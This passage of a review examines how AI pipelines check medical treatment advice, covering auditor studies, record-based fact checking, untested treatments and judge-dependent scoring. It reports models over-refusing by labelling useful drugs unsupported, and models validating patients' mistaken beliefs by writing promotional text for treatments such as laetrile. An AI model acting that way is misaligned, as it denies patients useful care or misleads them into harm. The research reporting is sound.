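Only some of these mistakes fit the name "over-refusal", which Ashrafi and colleagues give this failure. With the checklist prompt, GPT-4o labelled 29 of the 60 cases unsupported, which could deny a patient a useful drug. It labelled the other 31 supported, so the doctor would get no warning that the patient might be too ill for the treatment. The study's overall safety score barely reflects these 31 cases because it gives the relevant fault a weight of 5%. They lower GPT-4o's score by only about 2.6 points out of 100 (5 × 31/60). GPT-4o scored 90.1 with this prompt, close to the auditor's 92.4.

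### Were the labels and the auditor built from the same rules?

Which cases were labelled as needing review depended heavily on ECOG performance status, a score for how active a patient is. A score of 0 means fully active, and 3 means spending more than half the day in a bed or chair. A score of 3 or more was one of the reasons for labelling a case as needing review, and the auditor has a rule for the same threshold.

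When the team removed this one rule, the auditor's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 80.0%, or 56 fewer correct labels out of 500. With the rule, the auditor had correctly labelled 56 of the 60 cases that needed review (93%). Because the two counts match, the rule very likely accounted for all of those successes, so the 93% mostly measures how well the auditor applies a threshold that its developers also used to write the labels.

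Ashrafi and colleagues ran two tests of whether the auditor had an unfair advantage. In the first, they removed the field that names the mutation, so the auditor had to find it in the written case. Accuracy stayed at 92.2%. In the second, they removed five of the 15 molecular profiles from its knowledge base. Accuracy on the 165 affected cases fell to 47.9% because the auditor classified sound recommendations as "insufficient information", though it still caught every planted safety fault. Both tests changed the auditor's information about mutations, but neither changed the definition of a patient who needs review. The team acknowledges that the labels, evidence and rules share a common design.

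The comparison still reveals a weakness in the language models. Their prompts included the same definition, with the ECOG threshold and examples, but the models did not apply it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are 2024 models, and newer ones may follow such definitions better.

Only 71% of the cases the auditor labelled as needing review actually needed it, according to the benchmark. The auditor was also worse than the best language-model set-up at deciding when to refer a case to an oncologist, with an F1 of 0.69 compared with 0.88.

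### Two oncologists, two readings

Two oncologists who treat lung cancer labelled 50 of the cases without seeing the official labels or each other's. The team deliberately included many hard cases, drawing 30 of the 50 from those on which the AI systems disagreed. One oncologist matched the official label in all 50 cases and the other in 34. Agreement between the two was moderate (κ = 0.553).

The two oncologists' 16 disagreements were rarely about whether a drug suited the mutation. The second oncologist matched the official label on 19 of the 20 unsupported proposals, but on only 1 of the 10 cases with insufficient information. In seven of the disagreements, the first oncologist followed the definition and required the patient's performance status and earlier treatments, while the second was willing to accept the drug on the available molecular evidence.

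Three more cases involved crizotinib, a drug approved for tumours with a change in the gene ROS1. The oncologists disagreed over whether approval was enough for a rating of "supported" or whether the drug also had to be the best choice. In two other cases, they disagreed over whether patients with an ECOG score of 3 always need review or whether that depends on how well people tolerate the particular drug.

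A perfect match by one oncologist shows that a specialist can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the definitions are right for practice. A pipeline that paused to request a missing ECOG score would seem careful to the first oncologist and perhaps pedantic to the second. If evaluators use one official label per case, they will count one of these reasonable positions as an error. A better test might report how often a system agrees with each expert.

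The 50 cases can't serve as independent proof of the auditor's accuracy either, since the team used them while refining it.

### Giving the judge the exceptions

Some of these failures have ordinary remedies. A pipeline can give the judge the whole case with every claim, as the GPT-5.4 results suggest. It can also search for conditions that would make a treatment wrong, including trial exclusions, dose adjustments and interactions with the patient's other drugs.

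*Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) pairs a model that proposes medicines with a model that criticises the proposals, and gives both cards of facts from the drug database DrugBank. In one example, the patient was a 71-year-old with heart failure, diabetes, kidney disease and atrial fibrillation. The critic objected to the diabetes drug metformin and the painkiller ketorolac because of the patient's kidneys. It later raised a risk of bleeding, which led the proposer to replace warfarin, an older anticoagulant, with apixaban. Without the cards, the critic raised neither concern. This was a single case, but it shows that a model may need a warning in its input before it acts on the risk.

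Another approach is to combine the patient's data and the medical rule in a database query, so that the judge doesn't have to connect them. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write such queries. To check "patient was given a vasodilator" (a drug that widens blood vessels), the query finds nitroprusside among the patient's medicines, then confirms in a general knowledge base that it is a vasodilator. A query for the apixaban case would compare age, weight and creatinine with the dosing criteria. It wouldn't miscount, but somebody would have to enter the criteria for each drug and use, and keep them up to date.

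Tests of these designs need questions that a model can't answer from the patient's general condition alone, because a system that called the drug unsafe for everyone in intensive care would often be right. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) pairs questions about the same hospital record, each asking whether a drug is contraindicated for the patient. The answer is yes for one drug and no for the other, so the patient's general condition doesn't determine the answer. One pair concerns an 83-year-old woman with 33 current medicines and no coded diagnoses. A pipeline that read only her list of diagnoses would find nothing to check the drugs against.

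### Checking facts in the patient's record

A check can confirm that the woman weighs 55 kg from her medical record, but not from the literature. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system that checks text about a patient against that patient's electronic record. The system splits the text into statements and the record's notes into facts, then retrieves up to 50 facts for each statement. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, labels each statement as supported, not supported (the notes contradict it or back only part of it), or not addressed.

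The team tested it on summaries of hospital stays for 100 patients, with one summary by the original doctor and one by a language model for each patient. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from the summaries, with three clinicians labelling each statement. (The final data release has 13,070.) In one model-written summary, the system caught a false claim that the patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock. According to the notes, doctors had intubated him for a procedure.

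On model-written summaries, the best versions of the system agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Two clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of single claims, so Chung and colleagues suggest that the system does better than the average clinician. But this comparison favours the system, because a consensus averages out individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than another clinician.

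A rough correction is possible. Suppose there are two possible labels and each clinician independently picks the right one with probability *p*. Two clinicians then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and the observed agreement gives *p*:

| | Two clinicians agree | Implied accuracy of one clinician | System agrees with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |
| Single claims | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |

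The system looks about as good as one clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on single claims. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives 93.2% for the version published in the journal *NEJM AI* and the same 88.5% for clinicians. If the 93.2% is also for single claims, it closes most of the gap.

The system was less reliable at explaining why a statement failed. It often chose "not supported" where clinicians had chosen "not addressed". Doctors would respond to these verdicts differently, since "not supported" suggests an error and "not addressed" may mean someone added new information. The problem was worst with summaries written by the original doctors. Merging the two verdicts raised agreement on those summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points, but only to about 79%.

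Those doctors had talked to the patients and read notes that the research records lack. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), which documents the data, reports that the records come from one Boston hospital and contain mainly intensive-care notes and heart and imaging reports, with nothing from outpatient clinics or the emergency department. A doctor who asks a chatbot a question will often also know things that aren't in the record, so checking the question against the record could flag accurate details.

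Retrieving more facts improved the verdicts, and the gains hadn't levelled off at 50 facts. Searching the whole record also worked better than searching only the current hospital stay. But it made little difference whether the facts were dated and listed in order or ranked by relevance, which suggests the judge barely used the dates. That would be a serious fault in a dosing check. If the woman weighed 64 kg two years ago and 55 kg last week, the record supports both weights, but only the recent one halves her dose. Dates matter for creatinine too, because it can change within days.

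Chung and colleagues list other limits:

- The system can't detect that a summary has left something out.
- It treats the record as true, including mistakes that clinicians have copied from one note to the next.
- It will mark much of a new patient's history as "not addressed", because the hospital has few notes to check it against.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes a way to detect omissions in summaries. Clinicians list the most important facts, and several models then vote on whether the summary includes each one. A similar list for apixaban would contain the patient's age, weight, creatinine, other medicines and any artificial heart valve.

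A record check also can't judge advice by itself. The notes can confirm that "she weighs 55 kg", but "she should take 5 mg" is an instruction, and Chung and colleagues treat instructions as statements that the record can't make true or false. If a hospital ran both kinds of check on the apixaban answer, the record would confirm her age and weight and the literature would confirm the standard dose, but the answer would still be wrong. A later step has to apply the dosing rule to the facts confirmed by both checks.

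### Facts that are in neither place

A record check will miss an artificial heart valve if the patient had her surgery abroad and nobody at this hospital has written it down, even when the search retrieves the warning about such valves. The pipeline can at least prompt the doctor to ask her. The benchmark in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) sorts tasks by whether the information should come from the electronic record, the patient or both. A treatment check could sort the facts its verdict depends on in the same way. It would look up her latest creatinine, and tell the doctor to ask about valve surgery and any medicines she buys without a prescription.

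A wrong diagnosis is harder to catch, because every later check is based on it. If somebody misread her heart tracing and she doesn't have atrial fibrillation, the literature will still support apixaban for atrial fibrillation, and the dosing rule will still give 2.5 mg. The record may even appear to confirm the diagnosis several times, if each new note copies it from the last. She would then risk bleeding from a drug she had no reason to take. Catching the mistake requires rereading the original tracing, which a pipeline that reads only the written notes can't do.

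The patient's preferences may not be written down. A note that she declined an anticoagulant last year is evidence of what she wanted then, but she may have changed her mind after a friend's stroke, so the doctor has to ask her.

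## What can a search confirm about a new or untested treatment?

A pipeline can catch the apixaban error because researchers tested the drug in a large trial and the FDA approved a dosing rule. No such trial or rule exists for a novel recommendation, meaning a treatment, combination or use that no published study has tested directly in the patients it is recommended for. A search will still find plenty of related material, but two cases show how poorly that material can predict whether a treatment works.

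In the 1980s, many doctors gave drugs such as flecainide and encainide to people who had survived a heart attack. Survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. It compared the drugs with a placebo only in people whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Echt and colleagues published the result in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 people taking flecainide or encainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

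The other case, which turned out better, involved idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease (iMCD), a rare immune disorder that can cause organ failure. About 35% of patients die within five years of diagnosis. According to Penn Medicine's *Treatment doctor tested on himself can put others into remission*, the approved drug, siltuximab, puts between a third and a half of patients into remission, and the rest have few options. A team at the University of Pennsylvania used machine learning to rank about 4,000 existing drugs as possible treatments, and adalimumab ranked first (Penn Medicine, 2025). Adalimumab blocks TNF, a protein involved in inflammation, and doctors already used it for other conditions.

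The team's laboratory work also supported this. The ASCO Post reports that TNF signalling was raised in patients with the most severe disease, and that patients' immune cells made more TNF than healthy people's when activated. A specialist in Vancouver then gave adalimumab to a man who was about to enter hospice care. Otto, writing for the university, says this was the first time the specialist had tried the drug in a patient with iMCD, and that the man was still in remission almost two years later.

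One recovery is weak evidence, and the news would probably not have covered a patient who died after trying a treatment a computer suggested. But several treatments had already failed for this man, so a long remission by chance seems unlikely.

Both proposals relied on the same reasoning: a drug acts on a process associated with worse disease, so the drug should help. A search could have found support for each drug's action and, in at least the heart case, good evidence for the link between the process and disease. Only treating people showed that one drug killed patients and the other may have saved one.

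### Four kinds of novelty

"New" covers proposals with very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Proposal | What a search can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Off-label use with some trials | The trial results, their certainty and the known harms | Whether the benefit holds for patients unlike those in the trials |
| New combination of tested drugs | What each drug does alone, and any known interaction | Whether the pair works better than either drug, or causes new harm |
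| Old drug for a new disease | Its safety record in other patients, any case reports, any registered trials | Whether it helps people with this disease |
| Treatment argued from mechanism alone | Whether the laboratory findings exist and fit together | Any effect in people, good or bad |

Off-label prescribing is the use of an approved drug for a purpose the regulator hasn't approved. Even so, some off-label uses are supported by good randomised trials, and a pipeline can check these in the usual way. Such a use counts as novel only when the patient differs from everyone in the trials.

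Drug combinations are easy to overrate because each drug may have excellent evidence on its own. If studies show that drugs A and B each shrink a tumour, a judge model will find strong support for each, but the two might still block each other's action or damage the same organ. A search for interactions can find a known danger, but if few people have taken the two drugs together, few interactions will have been reported, even if the combination is dangerous.

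When an old drug is proposed for a new use, its safety record is the most useful thing a search can find. Doctors knew adalimumab's usual doses and side effects long before anyone tried it for iMCD. That knowledge only partly applies to the new use, because people with failing organs may tolerate a drug worse than people with arthritis. Flecainide also had a safety record, but it increased deaths when given to heart-attack survivors.

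A treatment proposed only on the basis of its mechanism has the least evidence behind it. A search can show that the mechanism is wrong, for example because the drug doesn't act on the protein it is claimed to block. That removes the only argument for the treatment.

A registered trial shows that some researchers thought the treatment worth testing, and it may give the patient a way to receive it under supervision. It doesn't show that the treatment works. If the trial ended years ago and nobody has published the results, there is more reason for doubt, though sponsors also stop trials for lack of money or volunteers.

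### True background, untested conclusion

Suppose a chatbot had recommended flecainide to a heart-attack survivor in 1988, with reasons. A pipeline that splits the answer would get something like this:

| Claim | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| Survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly | Supported |
| Flecainide suppresses extra heartbeats | Supported |
| This patient has frequent extra heartbeats | Supported by the record |
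| Flecainide will make this patient less likely to die | Not found |

Three of the four claims pass, so the answer scores 75% on a *FActScore*-style count. Adding six true background claims about the heart would raise the score to 90% without strengthening the case for giving the drug.

Rejecting the whole answer when any claim is unsupported would catch an unsupported conclusion, but only if "not found" counts as unsupported and the step that splits the answer into claims keeps the conclusion as a separate claim. That step may instead reduce "flecainide will help because it suppresses extra heartbeats" to "flecainide suppresses extra heartbeats", so the claim that the drug will help is never checked.

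A developer could have the splitter mark the claim that the advice depends on, then report that claim's verdict separately from the rest. In treatment advice, this is nearly always a claim about an outcome the patient would notice, such as living longer or having less pain. A claim about a heart tracing or a blood level can be true even if the treatment doesn't improve that outcome.

### Evidence about something nearby

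When the pipeline does search for the central claim, it will usually give the judge something on the right topic to read, whether or not that settles the claim. Deka and Singh's PubMed search returned abstracts for 87% of the claims. Where they knew which article a claim came from, that article was among the top ten results only 22% of the time.

For adalimumab in iMCD, the search might return a trial of siltuximab in iMCD and a trial of adalimumab in arthritis. Together they mention both the drug and the disease, so a careless judge could count them as support for the claim even though neither trial tested adalimumab in iMCD. Under GRADE, both trials are indirect evidence, so a panel would lower its certainty rating.

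Deka and Singh describe two opposite mistakes a judge can make here. It will mark too many claims "supported" if it treats every abstract on the topic as support, and too many "contradicted" if it treats the lack of direct evidence as a refutation.

One remedy is to ask the judge for two ratings. Krishna and colleagues, who studied judges that count one trial twice, had their models score how directly a single passage supports the claim and how strongly all the evidence justifies the claim as written. The arthritis trial might strongly support "adalimumab reduces inflammation" but give very little justification for "adalimumab treats iMCD". Their instructions also define confidence as the model's confidence in its own assessment, not the likelihood that the medical claim is true. This distinction is useful for an untested treatment because a judge can be very confident that nobody has tested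 it.

### When the query contains the conclusion

A query such as "adalimumab Castleman remission" will find the man in Vancouver if his story is online, but it will miss patients for whom the drug failed, partly because nobody may have written about them and partly because the word "remission" favors reports of success.

People search this way too, usually without meaning to. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 674 participants to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Each participant typed a query into what looked like an ordinary search engine, but it searched Google for either the "health benefits" or the "health risks" of that item, chosen at random. Those who saw the "benefits" results then rated the item as healthier, averaging 4.30 compared with 3.62 for those who saw the "risks"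 results. Both groups found their results equally useful and relevant, so they had no obvious reason to search again.

Only 11% of the participants said they had written their query to confirm what they already believed. In a related test about caffeine, Leung and Urminsky showed everyone the same results but told them the results came from different queries. Beliefs no longer differed, which suggests that the effect came from the results rather than the wording alone. They also found that changing the search engine to return broader results worked better than advising people to search more carefully. The developer of a pipeline should therefore fix the queries rather than rely on doctors to phrase questions neutrally.

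*Failing to Falsify* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models. It tests which evidence a model chooses to collect, whereas most earlier work tested whether a model judges evidence unfairly once it has been given a claim. The study builds on a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people try to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other triples. Most people propose triples that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and so never discover that the rule allows any three increasing numbers.

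Xiao and Yu's tests with invented documents show that a user's wrong suggestion can disrupt a model's check at different stages. When the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it, GPT-5.6 Luna's searches returned the contrary evidence 55.5 percentage points less often than without a suggestion. Qwen3-Next found the evidence nearly as often as before but opened it 32.5 points less often. GLM-5 found and opened it about as often as before but was still 21 points less accurate. Better queries would help Luna but could do little to improve GLM-5's accuracy.

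A correct suggestion generally made the models more accurate. A test made mostly of true claims would therefore overstate how well a pipeline judges claims, because its tendency to agree would usually produce the right answer.

A model's earlier searches can also affect its later ones. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of either ten steps along a fruitless path or an equally long series of irrelevant searches. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 87% of runs with the irrelevant record and 23.5% with the fruitless one. For the other models, the difference was much smaller, at most 17 points. It would be prudent to check a treatment idea in a new session rather than in the conversation that produced it, at least until someone has tested the model for this effect.

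### The same evidence, asked about differently

The wording of a question can change a model's conclusion even when the model is given the evidence and doesn't have to search for it. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the abstracts of trials from Cochrane reviews. They asked about the treatment in opposite ways, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?", using the same abstracts both times. Another model then recorded whether each answer concluded that the outcome was higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

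Across 6,614 pairs of questions, the two answers reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. That sounds alarming, but when Yun and colleagues asked the same positive question twice, the answers agreed only 76.2% of the time. So the wording accounts for about four percentage points of disagreement, and ordinary variation between runs for far more. (Some of that variation may also come from the model that classified the answers.)

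The effect was larger when the user kept pressing over four turns, moving from the "how effective" or "how ineffective" question to a friend's story and then a decision. Agreement in these conversations was 70.7% for opposite wordings and 78.4% for repeated ones. Using plain rather than technical language made no detectable difference. Yun and colleagues had expected plain questions to do worse. They suggest that using fixed abstracts may have prevented this, since a patient who searches in everyday words might retrieve different papers.

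*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* tested wording in a similar way, using health questions from two public collections on misinformation. Each question had a neutral version, one that assumed the right answer and one that assumed the wrong answer. Models did best on the versions that assumed the right answer and worst on those that assumed the wrong one.

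A pipeline could test its judge with little extra work by checking both "adalimumab works for iMCD" and "adalimumab doesn't work for iMCD", with a separate search for each. If the judge marks both claims as supported, it is following their wording rather than the evidence. If it marks neither as supported, the question is probably still open.

### Patients who already believe in a treatment

Wording had a larger effect in a study of cancer treatment. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, use "validation bias" to mean a model's tendency to affirm a patient's mistaken belief instead of correcting it. They crossed three factors, each with two options:

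- the treatment was either standard (such as chemotherapy or mastectomy) or alternative (such as laetrile, colloidal silver or ivermectin),
- the user either favoured the treatment or doubted it,
- the questions came either in one conversation or as separate prompts.

The study tested 14 models from six companies on 15 treatments of each type. Every test used the same five messages. The user asked about the treatment, mentioned a friend's experience, asked for confirmation that it was safe (or dangerous), thanked the model for advice it hadn't given, and finally asked for promotional text for a blog. The positive and negative versions differed only in a few words. GPT-5 mini scored each set of five replies out of 12. A set counted as unsafe if it scored 5 or less or included a critical failure, such as endorsing something harmful.

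Of the 1,680 planned conversations, 1,272 had complete replies. The user's attitude made a large difference to the share that were unsafe:

| | User favoured the treatment | User doubted the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative treatments | 15.4% | 1.6% |
| Standard treatments | 8.7% | 13.4% |

When the user's view contradicted the evidence, 14.4% of conversations were unsafe, compared with 5.1% when it agreed. Most of the difference came from the alternative treatments. For standard treatments, the gap could have been due to chance (*P* = 0.06).

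The name "validation bias" covers a little more than the study found. Of the 111 conversations with a critical failure, 105 involved promotional text. A model that writes any advertisement it is asked for would fail when asked to promote laetrile and pass when asked to warn people off it, even if its beliefs about laetrile never changed. The average score for factual accuracy fell only from 2.80 to 2.68 out of 3. When the user's view was mistaken, models were better at explaining why a friend's story is unreliable. So the study is better evidence that models will help to sell a bad treatment than that they come to believe in it, though the difference may not matter to a patient who reads the text.

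Conversations were safer than separate prompts, with 5.2% unsafe compared with 14.7%. Yun and colleagues found the opposite for consistency. Conversations may have been safer because the separate prompts were harder to answer well, since "thank you for your advice" makes little sense as an opening message.

The percentages may understate the true rate of unsafe replies because GPT-5 mini, which judged them, graded leniently. In a trial run it rated 61 of 88 conversations "strong", while the human reviewers settled on 42. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and none of them searched. Their rates of unsafe replies ranged from 0.8% for three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini) to 36.8% for a small DeepSeek model. The study therefore shows how a user's belief can affect an answer, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in current systems that search.

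Several of the alternative treatments are old drugs that people propose for a different disease. Ivermectin treats parasites, and supporters of its use against cancer cite laboratory findings. If a frightened patient wants to confirm that "ivermectin kills cancer cells", a pipeline may find real papers on cells in a dish and mark the claim as supported.

### How often does direct evidence exist?

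How many patients this affects depends on how often a treatment question has no published study behind it. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems*, Low, Jackson and colleagues (2024) collected 50 questions that doctors had asked or that resembled doctors' questions. (The journal *Digital Health* published the final version in 2025.) Three reviewers searched the literature for each question and called it novel if they found no obvious match for its combination of disease, treatment, comparison and outcome.

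On that test, 23 of the 50 questions were novel. One asked whether women under 35 with ulcerative colitis spend less time in hospital on adalimumab or on infliximab, both common drugs for the disease. Another asked whether people with sleep apnoea have fewer heart attacks and strokes on one type of diabetes drug than on another. Only the exact combination in each question had no match, so many of these treatments were far better tested than adalimumab was in iMCD.

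Nine physicians rated answers from five systems, including OpenEvidence and ChatRWD. ChatRWD runs a new comparison on the health records of 63 million US patients instead of searching the literature. The table shows how often most of the physicians rated an answer both relevant and based on evidence.

| | Questions with published studies (27) | Novel questions (23) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 37% | 9% |
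| ChatRWD | 52% | 65% |

The physicians agreed that 86% of OpenEvidence's 43 answers were based on evidence, but that only 28% were fully relevant. OpenEvidence rarely invented anything, but it had mostly found real studies of a related but different question. Most of these answers would have passed a check of the citations alone.

ChatRWD's results suggest that a novel question sometimes needs new data rather than a better search. But its comparisons are observational. One compared surgery for sleep apnoea with the drug liraglutide, and doctors will have chosen different patients for each. The physicians also attributed problems in about 45% of its answers to a badly specified study, including one that counted antibiotics as migraine medicines.

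Many of the study's authors work for Atropos Health, which makes ChatRWD. The team picked only questions that ChatRWD might be able to answer, left out questions about dose, and couldn't hide from the physicians which system had written each answer. The study also tested systems from 2024. These problems affect the comparison between products more than the share of novel questions, but that share still depends on which 50 questions the team picked.

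*Answered with Evidence* (2025), a larger study also from Atropos Health, used thousands of questions from physicians and found a broadly similar pattern. Systems that searched PubMed gave evidence-supported answers to about 44% of the questions, and a library of new observational studies did so for about 50%. Together they covered just over 70%. The questions without a supported answer include both those that nobody has studied and those for which the search missed a study, so these figures give only a rough upper limit on how often direct evidence is missing.

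Low and colleagues also write that nearly 80% of care decisions lack high-quality evidence. That figure is much less reliable because it comes from a 2010 article in the journal *Congenital Heart Disease*, and there is no good reason to think that most of medicine resembles the treatment of children born with heart defects.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, claims that in the vast majority of situations nobody can check whether a model's treatment plan is correct, so users have to rely on the soundness of the method that produced it. This is too pessimistic about a plan like the apixaban dose, where a clear rule exists, but about right for novel recommendations.

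### What a pass is worth

Here is an illustrative calculation. Suppose that 10% of plausible new treatments work. A check returns "supported" for 90% of those that work and for 60% of those that don't, because failed ideas often have true background claims too. For 1,000 proposals:

| | "Supported" | Any other verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments that work | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Treatments that don't work | 540 | 360 | 900 |

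Of the 630 proposals that pass, 90 work. Passing raises the chance that a treatment works from 10% to about 14%, so six in seven of the "supported" treatments would still fail, and some of those would do harm.

Even if a check recognises 90% of effective treatments, a pass is weak evidence when the check also returns "supported" for 60% of treatments that don't work. If 100 of 1,000 proposed treatments work, the check would have to pass only 10% of the other 900 for a pass to mean a 50% chance that a treatment works (90 ÷ (90 + 90) = 50%). That chance also depends on the share of proposals that work. If only 1% did, which may be generous for ideas that a model produces by the thousand, a pass from the original check would raise the chance to 1.5%.

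A second check would raise the chance from 10% to 20% if its errors were independent of the first check's. In practice it would add less, because it would rely on the same papers about the same mechanism.

### Rejecting a good idea

A stricter check would return "supported" only when it finds direct evidence in people. A novel treatment has none by definition, so the check would reject all 1,000 proposals, including the 100 that work. It would have stopped doctors from giving flecainide to heart-attack survivors, but it would also have found no support for adalimumab in the Vancouver case.

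Every treatment that works was once untested, so how much a lack of studies should count against an idea depends on whether anyone would have tested it by now if it were any good. The absence of a good trial showing benefit is somewhat discouraging for a cheap vitamin that people have taken for the common cold for decades, but it doesn't count against a drug-disease match that a computer proposed last month. Rare diseases are closer to the second case because there are few patients to study. Only about 5,000 Americans a year are diagnosed with Castleman disease, and a small fraction of them have the severe form and don't respond to siltuximab.

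Evidence can also exist for some time before a medical search can find it. RARE Daily's *Every Cure Says First Life Saved with AI-Discovered Repurposed Medicine* reported the adalimumab case in July 2023, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the team's letter in February 2025. In the 19 months between, a pipeline that searched only journal articles would probably have found nothing. A web search would have found the report, but its source was a charity announcing its own success.

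What a doctor should do about an untested treatment depends mostly on the alternatives. The man in Vancouver had none left. A heart-attack survivor with extra heartbeats and no symptoms could safely have gone without the drug, as the low death rate on placebo showed. A search can find how patients do on the usual care, which harms to watch for, and whether a trial is recruiting, even though it can't confirm that the new treatment works. A pipeline can confirm that the idea has no direct evidence, but not that the patient shouldn't have the treatment.

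### "Plausible, untested"

The four usual verdicts don't describe these proposals well. "Supported" is too strong and "contradicted" is false. "Partially supported" suggests that somebody tested the treatment and got a partial result. "Not found" is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish a plausible proposal, such as adalimumab for iMCD, from an implausible one, such as crystals for iMCD.

A better verdict would be "plausible, untested", with the parts shown separately. For adalimumab, just before the first patient received it, a report might have read:

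| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Has anyone tested it in iMCD? | No study found (databases and date of search listed) |
| Is the mechanism sound? | Laboratory findings agree, but come from one team |
| What harms are known? | Those seen in other diseases, including serious infections |
| What else could the patient have? | Siltuximab, then chemotherapy, after which patients often relapse |
| Is a trial open? | Result of a registry search |

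"Plausible" means only that nothing known rules the treatment out, so it should not serve as a weaker word for "supported". Flecainide was plausible, and it suppressed abnormal heart rhythms as doctors expected, but it increased deaths among patients who had had heart attacks.

It also helps to say whether a treatment claim could be tested. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, asked annotators whether each claim was "RCT-verifiable", meaning that a practical and ethical randomised trial could support or refute it, even if nobody has run one yet. Annotators who said no had to give a reason, such as an unethical treatment. An untested claim that qualifies should be tested in a trial, but there may only ever be observational evidence for one that doesn't, so there is no point in waiting for a trial.

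There is little evidence that models use a verdict like this without help. They can decline to answer. When Low and colleagues told three chatbots to reply "I do not know the answer" where appropriate, the chatbots gave no usable answer to between 22% and 42% of the questions. But few of their other answers were both relevant and based on evidence, so they weren't good at choosing when to decline.

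Results look similar in tests that include a label for open questions. GPT-5's "no evidence" verdicts on Cochrane questions were right only 30% of the time. In Deka and Singh's test, systems that had to write out their evidence along with a verdict reached a macro-F1 of at most 0.483. Two biotechnology students reviewed 100 of these outputs. They agreed on whether the verdict was correct in 69 cases, and judged it correct in only 13 of those. Their overall agreement was poor, so the count of 13 is uncertain.

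The language models in Ashrafi and colleagues' lung-cancer audit did better, labelling nearly all drugs for unproven targets "unsupported". But that label doesn't distinguish a promising but untested treatment from one that failed in a trial.

Researchers could test this directly by asking models for a verdict on treatments in newly registered trials before the results are out, then comparing the answers with the results. A good model would label nearly all of the treatments untested when first asked. Older cases such as CAST wouldn't work as well, because the trial's results are already in the models' training data.

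## Can the results be used to score or train models?

A checking pipeline that misses half the errors is a weak safeguard for any one patient, but it could still rank models correctly. If it misses half of every model's errors and rarely raises false alarms, the model with the most flags also has the most errors. Developers depend on this when they average verdicts into a benchmark score or use them as a reward in training. The scores become unreliable if the pipeline catches a larger share of one model's errors than another's, or if a model can raise its score without giving better advice.

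### Correcting a score for the checker's mistakes

The flagged claims are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true error rate)

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true rate:

true error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a pipeline flags 4% of a model's claims and has the 46% sensitivity and 99% specificity found in the Munich tumour-board cases, the estimate is 0.03 ÷ 0.45, or about 6.7%.

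When errors are rare, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity is 97% instead of 99%, the same 4% flag rate implies an error rate of only 2.3%. At 96%, it implies no errors, because false alarms would account for every flag.

Sensitivity matters most when it differs between models. Here the pipeline flags more of model B's claims than model A's, with a specificity of 99% for both:

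| Model | Flagged | Sensitivity | Estimated true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 46% | 6.7% |
| B, if its errors are as hard to catch as A's | 5% | 46% | 8.9% |
| B, if its errors are easier to catch | 5% | 70% | 5.8% |

In the last row, B has the worse score but the lower error rate. This could easily happen if B makes crude mistakes, such as tenfold overdoses, while A gets thresholds slightly wrong, or if A comes from the same family as the judge model and shares its misconceptions.

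An evaluator can avoid assuming that the check is equally sensitive to each model's errors by having clinicians label a random sample of each model's claims, including ones that passed. This is expensive because clinicians would have to label many passed claims to find a few errors. At these rates, 100 passed claims from model A would contain only about four.

### A safety gain that halved under another judge

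*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. The July study gave four models clinical questions, many with important details removed. Each model answered once with an ordinary prompt and once with a cautious prompt that told it to list the evidence present and missing, decide whether this was enough, and avoid definite advice if it wasn't. A judge then checked the answers for "unsafe overconfidence", meaning definite advice on inadequate information. Averaging the judge's verdicts raises the same problem, even though the judge didn't search for evidence.

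GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, marked 49.3% of the ordinary answers unsafe and 24.7% of the cautious ones, an improvement of 24.7 percentage points. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 1,200 pairs of answers, the improvement was 13.1 points. The improvement was probably real, since it appeared with both judges, but its size depended on which model judged the answers.

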